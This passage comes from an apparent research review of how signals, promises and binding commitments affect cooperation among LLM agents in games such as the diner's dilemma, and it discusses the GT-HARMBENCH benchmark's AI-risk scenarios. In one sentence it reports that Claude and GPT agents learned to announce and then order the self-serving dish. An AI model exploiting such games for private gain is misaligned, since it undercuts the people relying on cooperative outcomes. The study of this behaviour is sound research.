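Signals thus sustained at least some cooperation in all three games when they cost between 0 and 0.5. The researchers set this range by default, so its upper end is not an estimate of the highest cost at which signals could work. Agents could choose between cheap and expensive signals, and in the stag hunt they settled mostly on cheap ones. Some expensive signals spread because they attracted enough cooperation to cover their cost, not because the cost made them more credible.

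### Binding commitments in written scenarios

A binding commitment, by contrast, changes what an agent gains from breaking its word. In the five-player diner's dilemma, ordering the expensive dish gives an agent $5 more enjoyment but adds $1.20 to its share of the bill, so it gains $3.80 whatever the others order. A fine of more than $3.80 for ordering it would make the cheap dish the better choice.

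Fining agents only for breaking their announcements would not be enough to make them order the cheap dish. They could announce the expensive dish and then order it, as Claude and GPT agents learned to do when there was no fine. Agents have to bind themselves to the cheap dish, which a selfish agent would do only if its commitment led enough others to order the cheap dish too. The conditional commitments described earlier make the others' orders depend on its commitment in this way.

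*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of changing a game to improve its outcome, a category that includes communication and commitment devices. The benchmark contains 1,535 written scenarios based on AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice.

Without such changes, 15 models chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 61% of cases on average. In scenarios structured like a prisoner's dilemma, the average was 47%, with individual models ranging from 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus). A contract could hardly improve the choices of a model that already cooperates 98% of the time, so the measured effect of a contract would depend heavily on which models the researchers tested.

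Mediation, the most effective of the five changes, improved outcomes by up to 31%. Cobben and colleagues describe this figure both as an increase in good outcomes and as a reduction in failures. From the average starting point of 61% good outcomes, a 31% relative increase would bring good outcomes to 80%, while a 31% relative reduction in failures would bring them only to 73%. Because the figure is for mediation, it doesn't measure how much more a binding contract achieves than a stated intention.

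The commitments in these scenarios also exist only as descriptions in the prompt. Each model answers once, nobody holds a deposit or collects a fine, and the model is never told whether the other side complied. A model that cooperates after reading that a contract is legally binding is responding only to a claim about enforcement.

### Words, cost or enforceability

The LLM followers in these experiments responded to words and numbers, though not always by cooperating more. No LLM agent had to pay for its signal, so it is still unknown whether a cost would make a first mover's message more persuasive to them. No LLM agent faced an enforced contract either.

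A version of the diner's dilemma could compare promises, signals and binding commitments. In one treatment, the first mover would announce that it will order the cheap dish. In a second, it would pay $1 to make the same announcement. In a third, it would deposit $4 that it loses if it orders the expensive dish. The deposit is larger than the $3.80 gain from breaking its word, so followers should expect the first mover to order the cheap dish whatever its motive. The $1 payment is the same for every type of first mover and doesn't change its incentives when it later orders. If followers trusted the first mover more after seeing it pay $1, they would be responding to the payment itself, even though it gives them little reason to.
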